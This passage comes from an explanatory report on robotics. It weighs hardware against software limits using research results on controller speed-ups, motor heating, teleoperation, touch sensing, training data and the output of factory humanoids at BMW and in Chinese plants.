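The second bound comes from delay, which leaves the first part of each chunk out of date on arrival. The last part is unreliable because it predicts too far ahead. Only the middle is usable, and playing the chunk faster shrinks it. If the reliable part of a chunk covers *T* seconds of demonstrated motion and the delay is *d* seconds, then at a speed-up of *s* something usable remains only if

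$$\frac{T}{s} > d \qquad\text{or}\qquad s < \frac{T}{d}$$

If the controller can reliably predict one second of motion and the delay is a quarter of a second, the speed-up has to stay below four. In a delicate step, where reliable prediction might reach only half a second ahead, it has to stay below two. This would explain why failures cluster, since the reliable part of the chunk varies during the task while the delay stays the same. Arachchige and colleagues derive a similar bound from the need to have the next chunk ready before the current one runs out.

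Computing delay can allow much higher speeds than a robot can reach. In *VOLT*, Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) used a controller that needed about 0.1 seconds to produce 32 actions, enough for 1.6 seconds at normal speed. By the formula, it could have run up to 16 times as fast if every action had been reliable, but the robot's actual limit was far lower. When they raised the speed until the tracking controller could no longer follow, success on two tasks fell by about 30 percent, and the robot saved little time because it had to repeat missed grasps.

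Faster computing or better prediction helps only in control-bounded stretches, and a better arm helps only in motion-bounded ones. After smoothing the movements, Yang and colleagues judged that their robot was motion-bounded for most of a shirt-folding run. This is the most direct evidence among these experiments of a learned controller reaching the limits of its hardware. Their judgment rests on the profile of one run and on the team's experience with one light, flexible arm, so a stiffer or stronger arm might have left more of the task control-bounded.

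### The exceed share

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for the collapse at two to three times demonstration speed. The tracking controller of their simulated arm can move it at most 5 centimetres along each axis per control step, or one metre per second at 20 steps a second. Merging neighbouring commands, a common way to speed up a demonstration, can produce a command that exceeds this limit. The tracking controller then cuts the movement short, so the arm stops before reaching the position given in the training data.

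The exceed share is the fraction of merged commands that go over the limit:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{merged commands beyond the limit}}{\text{all merged commands}}$$

Take an invented demonstration of eight commands along a straight line, covering 18 centimetres. The table shows two ways of shortening it.

| Version | Commands (cm) | Exceed share | Distance the arm covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
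| Original | 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 0 | 18 cm | 1 |
| Every two commands merged | 3, 6, 7, 2 | 2 of 4, or 0.5 | 15 cm | 2 |
| Merged only where the sum stays within 5 cm | 3, 2, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 0 | 18 cm | 1.33 |

In the second row, the arm falls one centimetre short on the 6-centimetre command and two short on the 7-centimetre one. A controller trained on this version learns to expect positions the arm will never reach. The third row shows the method Li and colleagues propose, which speeds up only the parts where the operator left some slack and does not aim for a set overall speed.

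In a simulated can-moving task, with 200 trials per setting, the controller succeeded 92 percent of the time at normal speed. Uniform speed-ups of 1.5, 2 and 3 times produced exceed shares of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.72, and success rates of 87, 60 and 1 percent. Merging within the limit succeeded 96 percent of the time and cut a successful attempt from 110 steps to 85. Uniform doubling cut it to 83 steps but succeeded more than a third less often than merging.

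The drop is steep because small shortfalls do little harm. When Li and colleagues briefly disturbed the robot's speed, the success rate stayed near normal until the path was off by 40 to 90 millimetres, depending on the task. Beyond that, the success rate fell to between 15 and 40 percent and stayed there.

The exceed share does not fully explain the failures. One way of choosing which parts to accelerate broke the limit as often and as badly as a uniform 1.5-fold speed-up, yet its success rate was 34 points lower. In a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, most ways of distributing the speed-up did about equally well up to 1.5 times. The method also helps little when the demonstrations are already fast. It gave speed-ups of 1.25 to 1.89 times with human demonstrations but only about 1.1 times with machine-generated ones, which used 95 percent of the permitted movement. With a larger,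 pretrained vision-language-action model, it lowered success from 87 to 71 percent, which is better than the 49 percent under uniform doubling but still too large a drop for the acceleration to be of much use. All of these results come from simulation.

### Is a controller limit a hardware limit?

The 5-centimetre cap is a setting in a tracking controller and is little guide to how fast motors can move. The research robot AthenaZero, with a fixed base and external power, threw a ball at about 30 times the speed that this cap allows. Raising such a cap has drawbacks, however. When Li and colleagues doubled the gain of their simulated arm, it overshot on large steps, and merging commands up to the old cap lowered the success rate by 24 points. Performance returned to normal when they halved the cap, so the stiffer setting had lowered the usable limit.

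Moon and colleagues ran the cleanest test on a real robot, because they changed only the tracking software and kept the same arm, gripper and learned controller. The ordinary software passed on each target without accounting for the arm's limits. When a target was too demanding, the software capped the torque, and the arm lagged or its safety system stopped it. Their replacement plans a smooth path within the arm's speed, acceleration and torque limits, slows the arm only where it reaches one of those limits, and joins each new chunk to the motion already in progress.

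With the ordinary software, the robot folded a towel within ten seconds in 4 of 30 trials. With the replacement, it did so in 29. The number of pieces of rubbish it put into a bin rose from none to 444 an hour, while cup stacking barely changed, from 28 successes to 29. The fault in the towel test lay in the software between the learned controller and the arm, but someone who had seen only the trials with the ordinary software could easily have blamed the controller or the arm.

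Moon and colleagues then retimed the training data to match the pace of the fastest quarter of their handheld demonstrations. Throughput on the rubbish task rose to as many as 809 items an hour, and the time to stack three cups into a pyramid fell from 6.02 to 3.50 seconds with no drop in the success rate. The year before, Arachchige and colleagues' system took 14.71 seconds to build the same pyramid and succeeded in only 40 percent of trials. The robots, learned controllers and amounts of training data all differed, so the fourfold gap cannot be attributed to any one method. But it does suggest that research arms can work well above the speeds that looked like a limit in 2025.

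The faster system's software still has to respect the arm's limits. The experiment shows that a robot can fail at speeds well below what its hardware allows because its software handles those limits badly. The method can also copy only a pace that a human demonstrator has already shown.

### How much speed software recovers, and what the objects allow

The results below come from real robots, each compared with a controller trained at the original pace on the same machine.

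| Experiment and task | Seconds per success | Speed-up | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, sorting bottles | 56.8 → 20.4 | 2.8 | 29 → 31 of 40 |
| Guo and colleagues, putting a pen in a cup | 19.5 → 8.3 | 2.3 | 16 → 24 of 30 |
| Oh and colleagues, straightening a rope | 14.8 → 5.6 | 2.6 | 12 → 16 of 20 |
| Oh and colleagues, carrying stacked blocks | 14.5 → 12.9 | 1.1 | 11 → 17 of 20 |
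| Moon and colleagues, stacking cups | 6.0 → 3.5 | 1.7 | 29 → 29 of 30 |
| Moon and colleagues, folding a towel | 5.5 → 3.9 | 1.4 | 29 → 30 of 30 |

Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues report similar gains on a Franka arm, averaging about 2.1 times over five tasks. Software alone can therefore roughly double the attempts per hour on many tabletop tasks, which, in the identity for physical output, increases output as much as doubling the fleet. This gain can't be repeated indefinitely. The robots that started slowest tended to gain most, so these figures reflect how slow the demonstrations were as much as how good the methods are. The samples are also small, and the teams chose tasks that their controllers could already do.

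The two tasks tested by Oh and colleagues show that the objects a robot handles can limit its speed, apart from any limit in the robot or its software. They compared robot demonstrations with videos of people doing the same job and sped up each phase according to how fast the people had done it. People straighten a rope with a quick swing, so the robot learned to move fast. They carry a loose stack of blocks carefully, so the robot gained little speed on that task, but it dropped or missed fewer blocks. (The method counts video frames, and the human recordings had twice as many per second, so it transfers the relative pace of the phases better than the absolute human speed.) When Oh and colleagues instead quadrupled the speed of the entire block task, the success rate fell to 25 percent.

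A method that uses only the robot's motion can miss this limit. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues had a robot carry a tower of loose blocks along a simple path. The geometric rule from Arachchige and colleagues' system marked the whole transfer as safe to accelerate, and the tower fell apart. A vision-language model given the demonstration video marked the transfer as a part to keep slow. A stronger motor would not have helped, but a gripper that held the tower steady might have.

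### Heat in longer runs

Most of these trials lasted from a few seconds to about a minute, which is too short to reveal a motor that overheats after ten minutes. Faster movements make overheating more likely because they require more torque, and heat rises with the square of torque. The longer tests were mainly of walking robots.

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, loaded a Unitree A1 quadruped with 3 kilograms and had it walk at one metre per second. Under an ordinary learned controller, a front knee motor overheated and the robot stopped after about 7 minutes. The same robot, with no change of parts, walked for over 27 minutes under a controller that received the motor temperatures as an input, and stopped when the battery ran out.

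Training such a controller is awkward because motors warm up slowly. A practice episode in simulation lasts 20 seconds, too short for a bad habit to show up as a high temperature. Qian and colleagues therefore penalised the rate of heating whenever it broke the condition

$$\dot{T} \le \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

where *T* is the motor's temperature, *T*<sub>max</sub> the limit, which they set at 60 °C, and *γ* a positive constant. A cool motor may heat up quickly, a motor near the limit only slowly, and one at the limit not at all. In simulation, the controller responded by standing taller and taking more frequent steps. The changed posture turned each unit of joint torque into more upward force at the foot, so the legs could carry the same weight with less torque. The outdoor runs began at different motor temperatures, so the fourfold gain in walking time is only approximate.

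Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, used the same condition for an 89-centimetre walking robot version of the Disney snowman. Its heavy head sits on a slim neck with room only for small actuators, and a costume traps their heat. The neck often overheated in early experiments. Larger motors would have spoiled the character's shape, so the designers trained the controller to take the neck's temperature into account while it followed the animators' movements.

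Protecting a robot's motors from overheating can make the robot walk less well. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, found that a single heat-aware controller walked cautiously even when the motors were cool, and lost its balance going down stairs. They kept an ordinary controller and added a second network that corrects its commands more strongly as the motors warm up. On a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, cobblestones and stairs, an A1 quadruped carrying 3 kilograms overheated after about 5 minutes under the ordinary controller, less than halfway round. With the correction, it finished in about 13 minutes, and no motor reached 50 °C.

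The robot was also tested in simulation with its motors starting at 58 °C, two degrees below the limit. Its motors overheated in about 70 percent of trials on stairs and slopes with the ordinary controller, and in fewer than 10 percent with the corrected one. But to keep the motors from heating further, the corrected controller turned the robot away from its planned path in about 70 percent of trials on stairs and 45 percent on slopes.

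## Robots under human control: is the body or the mind at fault?

When a robot fails a task under a learned controller, the failure alone seldom shows whether the body or the controller caused it. A more direct test is to have a person teleoperate the same robot. If the person can do the task, the body is good enough for it and the controller is at fault.

If the person fails too, the result is harder to interpret. The robot may be unable to do the task, or the headset and handles used to control it may be too crude. The test can also overstate what the robot's hardware can do, because an operator standing next to it sees the scene with their own eyes, while a learned controller has only the robot's cameras.

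### Binder's argument and its premises

Binder's claim that hardware is not the bottleneck rests largely on historical cases of this test. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. Machines did skilled work when a person did the seeing and thinking. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots.

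Binder also argues that skilled work does not require a dexterous hand. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, and today's robot hands are better than that. Production demands dexterity mainly because engineers designed it around human hands, and a factory built for robots could mount tools directly on the robots' arms.

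The remaining premise is about software. An AI system able to do every job that people do remotely would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and a grasp of how objects behave. Binder argues that a system with those skills could also operate a robot.

The historical premises are sound, but they leave out speed and cost. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so nobody needed it to match an ordinary worker's pace. A welder with a split hook can also feel resistance through a human shoulder, and often has a second, natural hand. The software premise is conditional, and Binder does not think current systems are close to meeting the condition.

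### One job done three ways

In March 2026 the company Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL, a public leaderboard that measures robots on a common warehouse job. The robot has to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, one at a time. People did the job both with their bare hands and by operating a Franka arm fitted with a two-fingered gripper. Four learned controllers then ran the same arm and gripper.

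| Condition | Items per hour | Seconds per item | Share of items moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 1,331 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Person operating the robot | 330 | 10.9 | 100% |
| Best learned controller | 64 | 56 | 48.5% |

The controller took about 21 times as long per item as a bare hand. That ratio splits into two parts:

$$\frac{t_{\text{controller}}}{t_{\text{hand}}} = \frac{t_{\text{operator}}}{t_{\text{hand}}} \times \frac{t_{\text{controller}}}{t_{\text{operator}}} \qquad\qquad 20.8 \approx 4.0 \times 5.2$$

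The factor of 4.0 measures the body plus the interface, because a person was in control both times. The factor of 5.2 measures the software, because the arm and gripper stayed the same.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a paper on the same benchmark, puts the software gap at a factor of about seven, because it counts a lost or dropped item as 240 seconds. No controller exceeded 19 percent of the operators' throughput on any of the four objects. The operators' pace comes from 396 runs, so it does not depend on one lucky demonstration.

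These figures cover one arm and one simple job. The team trained all four controllers on the same set of about 13 hours of demonstrations, with default settings, and newer models have appeared since. Better training would probably narrow the software gap, but it would not change the fourfold gap between the hand and the human-operated robot.

Experiments on other tasks found a similar gap. In *Duet* (2026), which tested four tasks for a pair of robots, people took an average of 42 seconds by hand and 228 by teleoperation, which was 3.8 to 8.1 times slower depending on the task. A controller trained on 50 robot demonstrations per task earned 48 to 67 percent of the available points for completing each stage. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) reports that picking up a pen took 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds with the best teleoperation method.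 Both methods succeeded in all 40 trials.

### How much of the operators' slowness comes from the interface

Several results suggest that operators cannot use everything the robot's body can do, which would make the fourfold gap an unfair measure of the body. In the bimanual experiments, scooping salt took 67 seconds with a virtual-reality interface and 37 seconds with the researchers' own interface.

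In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) isolated one element missing from the interface, the shape of the contact at the fingertip. They built a simple robot finger that moves up, down and sideways, with a touch sensor at its tip. Participants first did each task with their own finger strapped to the machine, which restricted them to the same movements. They then operated the robot finger through a handle that passed on the forces the robot finger met. In some trials, a small display under the operator's fingertip also reproduced the contact's shape by inflating up to 32 tiny domes.

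Twelve people used a robot finger to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart without looking, and ten used it to roll a peg forwards and back. With the full display, the average time fell by 46 percent for the buttons and 33 percent for the peg. The finger was the same throughout, so much of the operators' slowness came from not receiving information that the robot already had.

Kota and colleagues also trained two controllers on the peg demonstrations, one on those where operators had the display and one on those where they did not. Both controllers received images from the touch sensor. The controller trained on demonstrations with the display was 29 percent faster. It succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, against 12 of 19 for the other, but with so few attempts the difference in success rate could be chance.

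The same robot also succeeds more often when a person and a learned controller share control. *SAPS* (2026) describes ways of blending an operator's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model. In tests with 13 operators and a real robot, every method succeeded more often than either the model or the operators alone.

In some machines, learned controllers already outperform human ones. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology that steers with a single camera, flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former world-champion pilots. A robot's body can therefore do at least as much as a human operator gets out of it, and sometimes more. This means that better software could gain more than the factor of five in the bin-picking test,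 and that the factor of four overstates the limits of the arm and gripper.

### Whether operated robots are good enough to earn their keep

A robot that can do a task under human control may still be too slow, costly or fragile to do it commercially. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but note that a robot can work 20 hours a day. In 20 hours, the PhAIL arm would move 1,280 items with the best controller tested, or 6,600 with software as good as its human operators. A person who kept up the bare-handed pace for eight hours would move about 10,600.

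By this estimate, the existing arm could produce about 60 percent of a worker's daily output if its software matched a human operator, compared with 12 percent with the software tested.

In the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant says neither is the limit, because people are still far cheaper than robots for many jobs. Another replies that software that could operate robots as well as people do would make them so profitable that manufacturers would build billions within a few years. The cost objection depends heavily on how fast the robot works. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. It would take about 24 weeks at the pace of the PhAIL operators, who were a quarter as fast as a bare-handed worker. It would take more than two years at the best controller's pace,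 not counting the cost of repairs or of the person who had to step in about every four minutes.

Wear could change this calculation. Tianji Intelligence (2026) rates its new 21-joint hand for one million grasps without a load. At the PhAIL operators' pace and 16 hours a day, the hand would reach that number in a little over six months.

### The dispute over hands and touch

The strongest doubts about robot bodies concern hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that no human-like robot hand has shown much general dexterity in decades of attempts. Jointed fingers have also been too weak, fragile and short-lived for industry, so the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s remains the most common robot hand.

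Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's robot hands would limit even perfect software. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, an advanced five-fingered model, can carry 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands the article cites have 17 and 94 sensors.

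Cameras cannot fully replace touch. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, notes that a hand on a bottle cap can look the same whether it is resting or squeezing hard. A stuck bolt does not move until it breaks free, so a controller that relies on sight alone may put the wrench in place and never pull hard enough.

Experiments show that even the human brain, an excellent controller, depends heavily on touch. Kota and colleagues cite studies in which researchers numbed people's fingertips. The participants had the same brains and muscles as before, but they gripped objects much harder than necessary, dropped them more often and relied more on sight.

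Brooks's second complaint is that companies teach robots dexterity from videos and teleoperation, which record movement but little force or touch. He quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says operators lack force feedback at the wrist, a sense of touch, and control of the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Judging from videos, Holson estimated that the resulting controllers are precise to about one to three centimetres.

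Since then, software has enabled simple grippers to do much finer work. The light arm that learned to place circuit boards with 0.2 millimetres of clearance did far better than Holson's estimate. In September 2025, Holson published 15 everyday challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Physical Intelligence's own account includes peeling an orange, which required the robot to balance its forces to avoid damaging the fruit.

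The results were less impressive on reliability and speed. Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of around 52 percent on these tasks, and the robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. Holson had called turning a key "a crazy hard precision skill", especially without force sensing. The robot did it without touch sensing, but the demonstrations did not show that it could open other locks.

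In Quanta Magazine, Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks many useful tasks do not need explicit force control, but that any useful autonomous humanoid will need more than position control. His view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Robots without touch can do many delicate tasks, but slowly and unreliably, and touch would probably help most with speed and reliability.

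Some of this requires no new hardware, because better controllers could make more use of the joint forces that many robots already estimate from motor current. But a robot usually needs a sensor in its finger to feel where an object touches the fingertip or whether the object has begun to slip, and most grippers don't have one.

### What robot models could do in late 2026

By late 2026, the best robot models could complete multi-step tasks most of the time after people had demonstrated them. ROBOTERA (2026), which makes five-fingered robot hands, reports that a robot with two of them, controlled by Nvidia's GR00T 2, prepared banana yogurt in 60 percent of trials and scooped granola in 80 percent. In 75 percent of trials of a third task, it struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water.

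Success rates were much lower on tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the robot. LiberAI (2026) tested its Liber-0 model ten times on each of 60 such tasks, and the model succeeded in 36 percent of the trials. Its success rate was 63.5 percent on picking up and placing objects, 34 percent on other manipulation, and 10.5 percent on a harder group that included long sequences of steps.

Models that control robots are also sensitive to changes that a person would barely notice. In the PhAIL tests, moving a camera to the other side of the bins cut one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) describes a controller that inserted a pipe in 93 percent of trials on one Franka arm but in only one of ten trials on a second arm of the same model. Small differences in calibration may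 therefore keep a copied controller from working equally well on every robot in a fleet.

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck for most applications is transferring skills to new objects and settings. They found exceptions in laundry folding and tidying, where Physical Intelligence's models worked in homes that were not in their training data.

General-purpose language models offer a test of Binder's software premise, since they already do a lot of remote work. A reader of the Inference Magazine article argues that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, so a truly powerful AI system should manage at least as well. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models in July. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds. Even with the simulation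 paused while the models computed, the best one completed only 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks when it moved an arm directly. Models did much better when they supervised a pretrained robot controller, but still worse than the controller did alone. Earlier models reduced the controller's performance by more than half, while the best current models reduced it much less. On tasks that the controller could not do alone, the strongest models improved the results.

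By November, newer models had improved, but grasping remained hard. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a test in which nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models placed five dishes in the rack in 90 trials. When they got a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without using its fingers.

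Language models, like human operators, can be held back by their interface. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With its original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. The same model and arms succeeded in all 10 attempts and took 4 minutes with new tools that let Astra adjust the speed and send several commands at once.

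### Training data and the number of robots

Language models learned from the text on the internet, but no comparable record of robot movements exists. Teleoperation produces data that fit the robot exactly, but every hour of it occupies a robot and a person. PhAIL's controllers moved an average of 71 spoons an hour after 340 minutes of spoon demonstrations, and 35 batteries an hour after 134 minutes of battery demonstrations. The difference may be because spoons are easier to pick up, however, and even with spoons the controllers moved only half the items in time.

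A rough calculation shows at what scale of data collection the number of robots starts to matter. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of video from cameras worn by people. A robot that records for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, produces 2,000 hours, so 500 robots could record a million hours in a year. But teleoperation is slow, and at the average 5.4-fold difference that *Duet* measured, recording as many completed tasks would take about 2,700 robots, or about a sixth of the 16,000 or so humanoids built in 2025. Dyna's next target, ten million hours, would take about 27,000 robots.

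The robots would also need to work in many different places, because a thousand robots in one building mostly record the same rooms. Robots in customers' homes and workplaces could provide that variety, but few customers will buy a robot until it works well. This helps explain why manufacturers sell so many of today's robots for data collection.

Recording people directly requires no robot. Dyna used no robot data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. With the same robot data in the later stage, more human video raised success on precision manufacturing tasks from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent. In one case, a pair of robot hands learned to twist open a bottle cap with 13 minutes of additional data.

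The kind of recording matters as well as the quantity. LiberAI found that 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves that measure hand movements trained a robot better than 2 million hours of web video. In another test, a robot trained on a quarter of the robot demonstrations and the full set of glove recordings scored 75.6 for progress on eight tasks, compared with 72.8 for one trained on all the robot demonstrations alone.

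Direct comparisons between human and robot data have had mixed results. *TouchBridge* (2026) converted recordings of human hands into robot demonstrations and compared them with an equal number of teleoperated demonstrations. *Pixel* (2026) trained controllers on recordings of people wearing sensors, with and without robot data. *ModPack* (2026) compared about an hour of demonstrations recorded using handheld grippers with an hour of teleoperation. *GHOST* (2026) used human demonstrations to train only the part of the system that sets intermediate goals, then replaced the human demonstrations with robot ones.

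| Study | Measure | Human recordings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TouchBridge* | Success on four tasks | 72.5% | 77.5% with robot data |
| *Pixel* | Progress on two tasks | 85% | 94% with both kinds |
| *ModPack* | Successful trials | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 with robot data |
| *GHOST* | Success at folding a towel | 40% | 90% with robot data for the goals |

In *ModPack*, the handheld grippers produced more than twice as many demonstrations in slightly less time, but the resulting controller succeeded half as often. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to the difference between a person holding a gripper and the robot that later does the task. *GHOST* points to a similar problem, because the part that moved the arm was the same in both tests and could fold towels well once it had accurate goals.

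One solution is to design the recording device and the robot hand together. The RAI Institute gives its handheld gripper and its motorised one the same fingers and sensors, so both record the same forces and similar images. For the GR00T 2 demonstrations, people wore an exoskeleton that matched the robot hand's joints and recorded force at the fingertips. These devices reduce the number of robots needed for training and capture some of the force data whose absence Brooks criticises.

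Simulation needs even less hardware, since thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. MonoRace learned to race by making millions of simulated attempts. But the RAI Institute warns that simulators still model flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts poorly, so they are least reliable for jobs such as folding laundry or plugging in cables.

Roboticists also disagree about how much collecting more data will help. In Quanta Magazine, Tedrake favours large-scale data collection and large pretrained models, while Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, expects today's vision-language-action designs to fail because they do not learn force and acceleration at a basic level. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, thinks even an internet-sized collection of movement data would probably not be enough on its own.

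## Records from machines at work

Laboratory trials usually end within minutes. A robot on a production line also waits for parts, recharges and breaks down, so its output over a year depends on much more than its speed in a trial. Companies publish few operating records, and most of those give totals such as hours and parts. They rarely include how often a person had to step in.

### A humanoid in a BMW body shop

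In 2025 Figure's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In each cycle it placed three parts on a fixture, where stationary robot arms welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. BMW Group gives the same totals but over ten months, and Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) adds that two robots took part.

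These totals give an average rate:

90,000 ÷ 1,250 = 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds

The station required a cycle of 84 seconds for three parts, or 129 parts an hour, and the robot averaged 56 percent of that pace. It may have spent much of the time waiting, so the average doesn't show that it was too slow. The robot helped to build about 30,000 cars, so it loaded one set of three parts per car, on average one set every two and a half minutes. If cars arrived at that rate, a faster robot would not have increased output.

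The same figures show how few of a robot's hours turn into work.

| Measure | Hours |
|---|---|
| 11 months, day and night | About 8,000 |
| Ten-hour shifts on every weekday of those months | About 2,400 |
| Recorded running time | 1,250 |
| Time needed for 90,000 parts at the required pace | 700 |

The last number is 9 percent of the first, or half that per robot if there were two. Most of the loss came from the schedule, because the robots worked one shift a day, five days a week, and Figure spent the early months testing.

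Figure aimed for its robots to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but it has not published the results. The company says the forearm, which has to fit three joints into a small space and gets hot, failed most often. In the next model, Figure 03, it removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist.

Workers do the same loading job, but Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that carmakers rarely publish cycle times for both people and humanoids. The 72 parts an hour are therefore better evidence of endurance than of speed. In 2026 Figure 03 began a different job at the plant, sorting loose components into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics there, said in August that humanoids were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots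 Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

On a simpler task, Figure 03 is almost as fast as a person. In May 2026, Figure held a ten-hour contest in which an intern and a robot picked up packages and placed them barcode down on a conveyor. ProPakistani's *human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reports that the intern handled 12,924 packages, at 2.79 seconds each, and the robot 12,732, at 2.83 seconds each. The robot led for a while when the intern took a bathroom break. Figure ran the contest itself, and the task was one repeated motion, so the result shows that the robot's body can keep up with a person for a full shift, but not that it can do a whole warehouse job.

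### Humanoids, workers and fixed arms in Chinese factories

Fifteen Kuavo humanoids from the company Leju load parts at 15 workstations at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the robots ran for about 1,000 hours in their first year and completed more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 percent.

| Who or what does the loading | Seconds per load | Loads per hour |
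|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm, at its fastest | 10 | 360 |
| Skilled worker | 15 | 240 |
| Kuavo, while working | 35–40 | 90–103 |
| Kuavo, averaged over the year's running time | 60 | 60 |

The last row treats the 1,000 hours as a total for all the robots, which would mean that each one ran for only about 67 hours in the year. If each robot had run for 1,000 hours, it would have finished four parts an hour.

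A Kuavo working without interruption for 20 hours would load about as many parts as a worker does in eight. At its recorded average, it would load a little over 60 percent of that number. ZhaoFeng wants to cut the cycle to 15 seconds. It accepts a slower machine for now because fixed arms are hard to adapt when a production line switches to another part, which happens often in small and medium-sized factories.

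When the robots arrived, they could not grip the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past also caused problems that laboratory training had not prepared the robots for. These problems seem to come from the controller, but the robots, with the same hands, are still less than half as fast as a worker, and the record doesn't show how much of that gap better software could close.

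In other Chinese trials, robots have ranged from faster than a person to far slower. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot called G2 that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with a 97 percent success rate, but only for one product category and one type of cloth. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), Aitu's chief executive says they work at 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency. The company still expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months.

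The robots also spend time away from the factory. When a 潮新闻 reporter visited a Zeekr car plant, its humanoids were back in the laboratory for retuning. Other manufacturers repeatedly refused visits, most often because their robots were also back in the laboratory for retuning.

### What 99 percent availability means

Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a machine is ready to work. It depends on how long the machine runs between stoppages and how long each stoppage lasts:

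$$A = \frac{\text{time between stoppages}}{\text{time between stoppages} + \text{length of a stoppage}}$$

A robot that needs five minutes of attention after every eight and a quarter hours of work has an availability of 99 percent. To reach 99.99 percent with five-minute stoppages, it would have to run for 833 hours between them. A robot this reliable would have stopped once or twice during the entire BMW pilot.

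Line owners have reason to want the higher figure because one stopped station soon stops the whole line if there is no stock of half-finished goods between stations. The last column below shows the share of time a line of 100 such stations would run if each stopped independently.

| Availability of one station | Lost in a 168-hour week | Lost in a 50-hour week | Line of 100 stations runs |
|---|---|---|---|
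| 99% | 101 minutes | 30 minutes | 37% of the time |
| 99.9% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 90% |
| 99.99% | 1 minute | 18 seconds | 99% |

BMW Group says the body shop at its Spartanburg plant makes 1,450 car bodies a day with more than 2,000 fixed robots. That is about one body a minute. If the shop ran day and night, it would lose about 100 bodies a week to a single station that worked 99 percent of the time and stopped all the others whenever it was down. Factories reduce such losses by keeping stock between stations and running some stations in parallel, and a carmaker can put an unproven robot where a stoppage does little harm.

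A high success rate doesn't guarantee high availability. At 98 percent, a Kuavo loading 60 parts an hour fails a little more than once an hour. Fifteen of them would fail about 18 times an hour, or about once every three minutes. Each failure takes a few seconds if the robot recovers by itself, but if a person has to walk over, the factory needs someone standing by for most of the shift.

Short tests also show little about rare failures. In a trial at an electronics manufacturer, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By a standard rule of thumb, when *n* attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is one in 761, or one error every two hours and 40 minutes at the robot's pace. By the same rule, a test would need about 30,000 tasks without an error, or more than 100 hours, to show that the robot fails less than once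 in 10,000 tasks.

### Hours lost to charging, repair and wear

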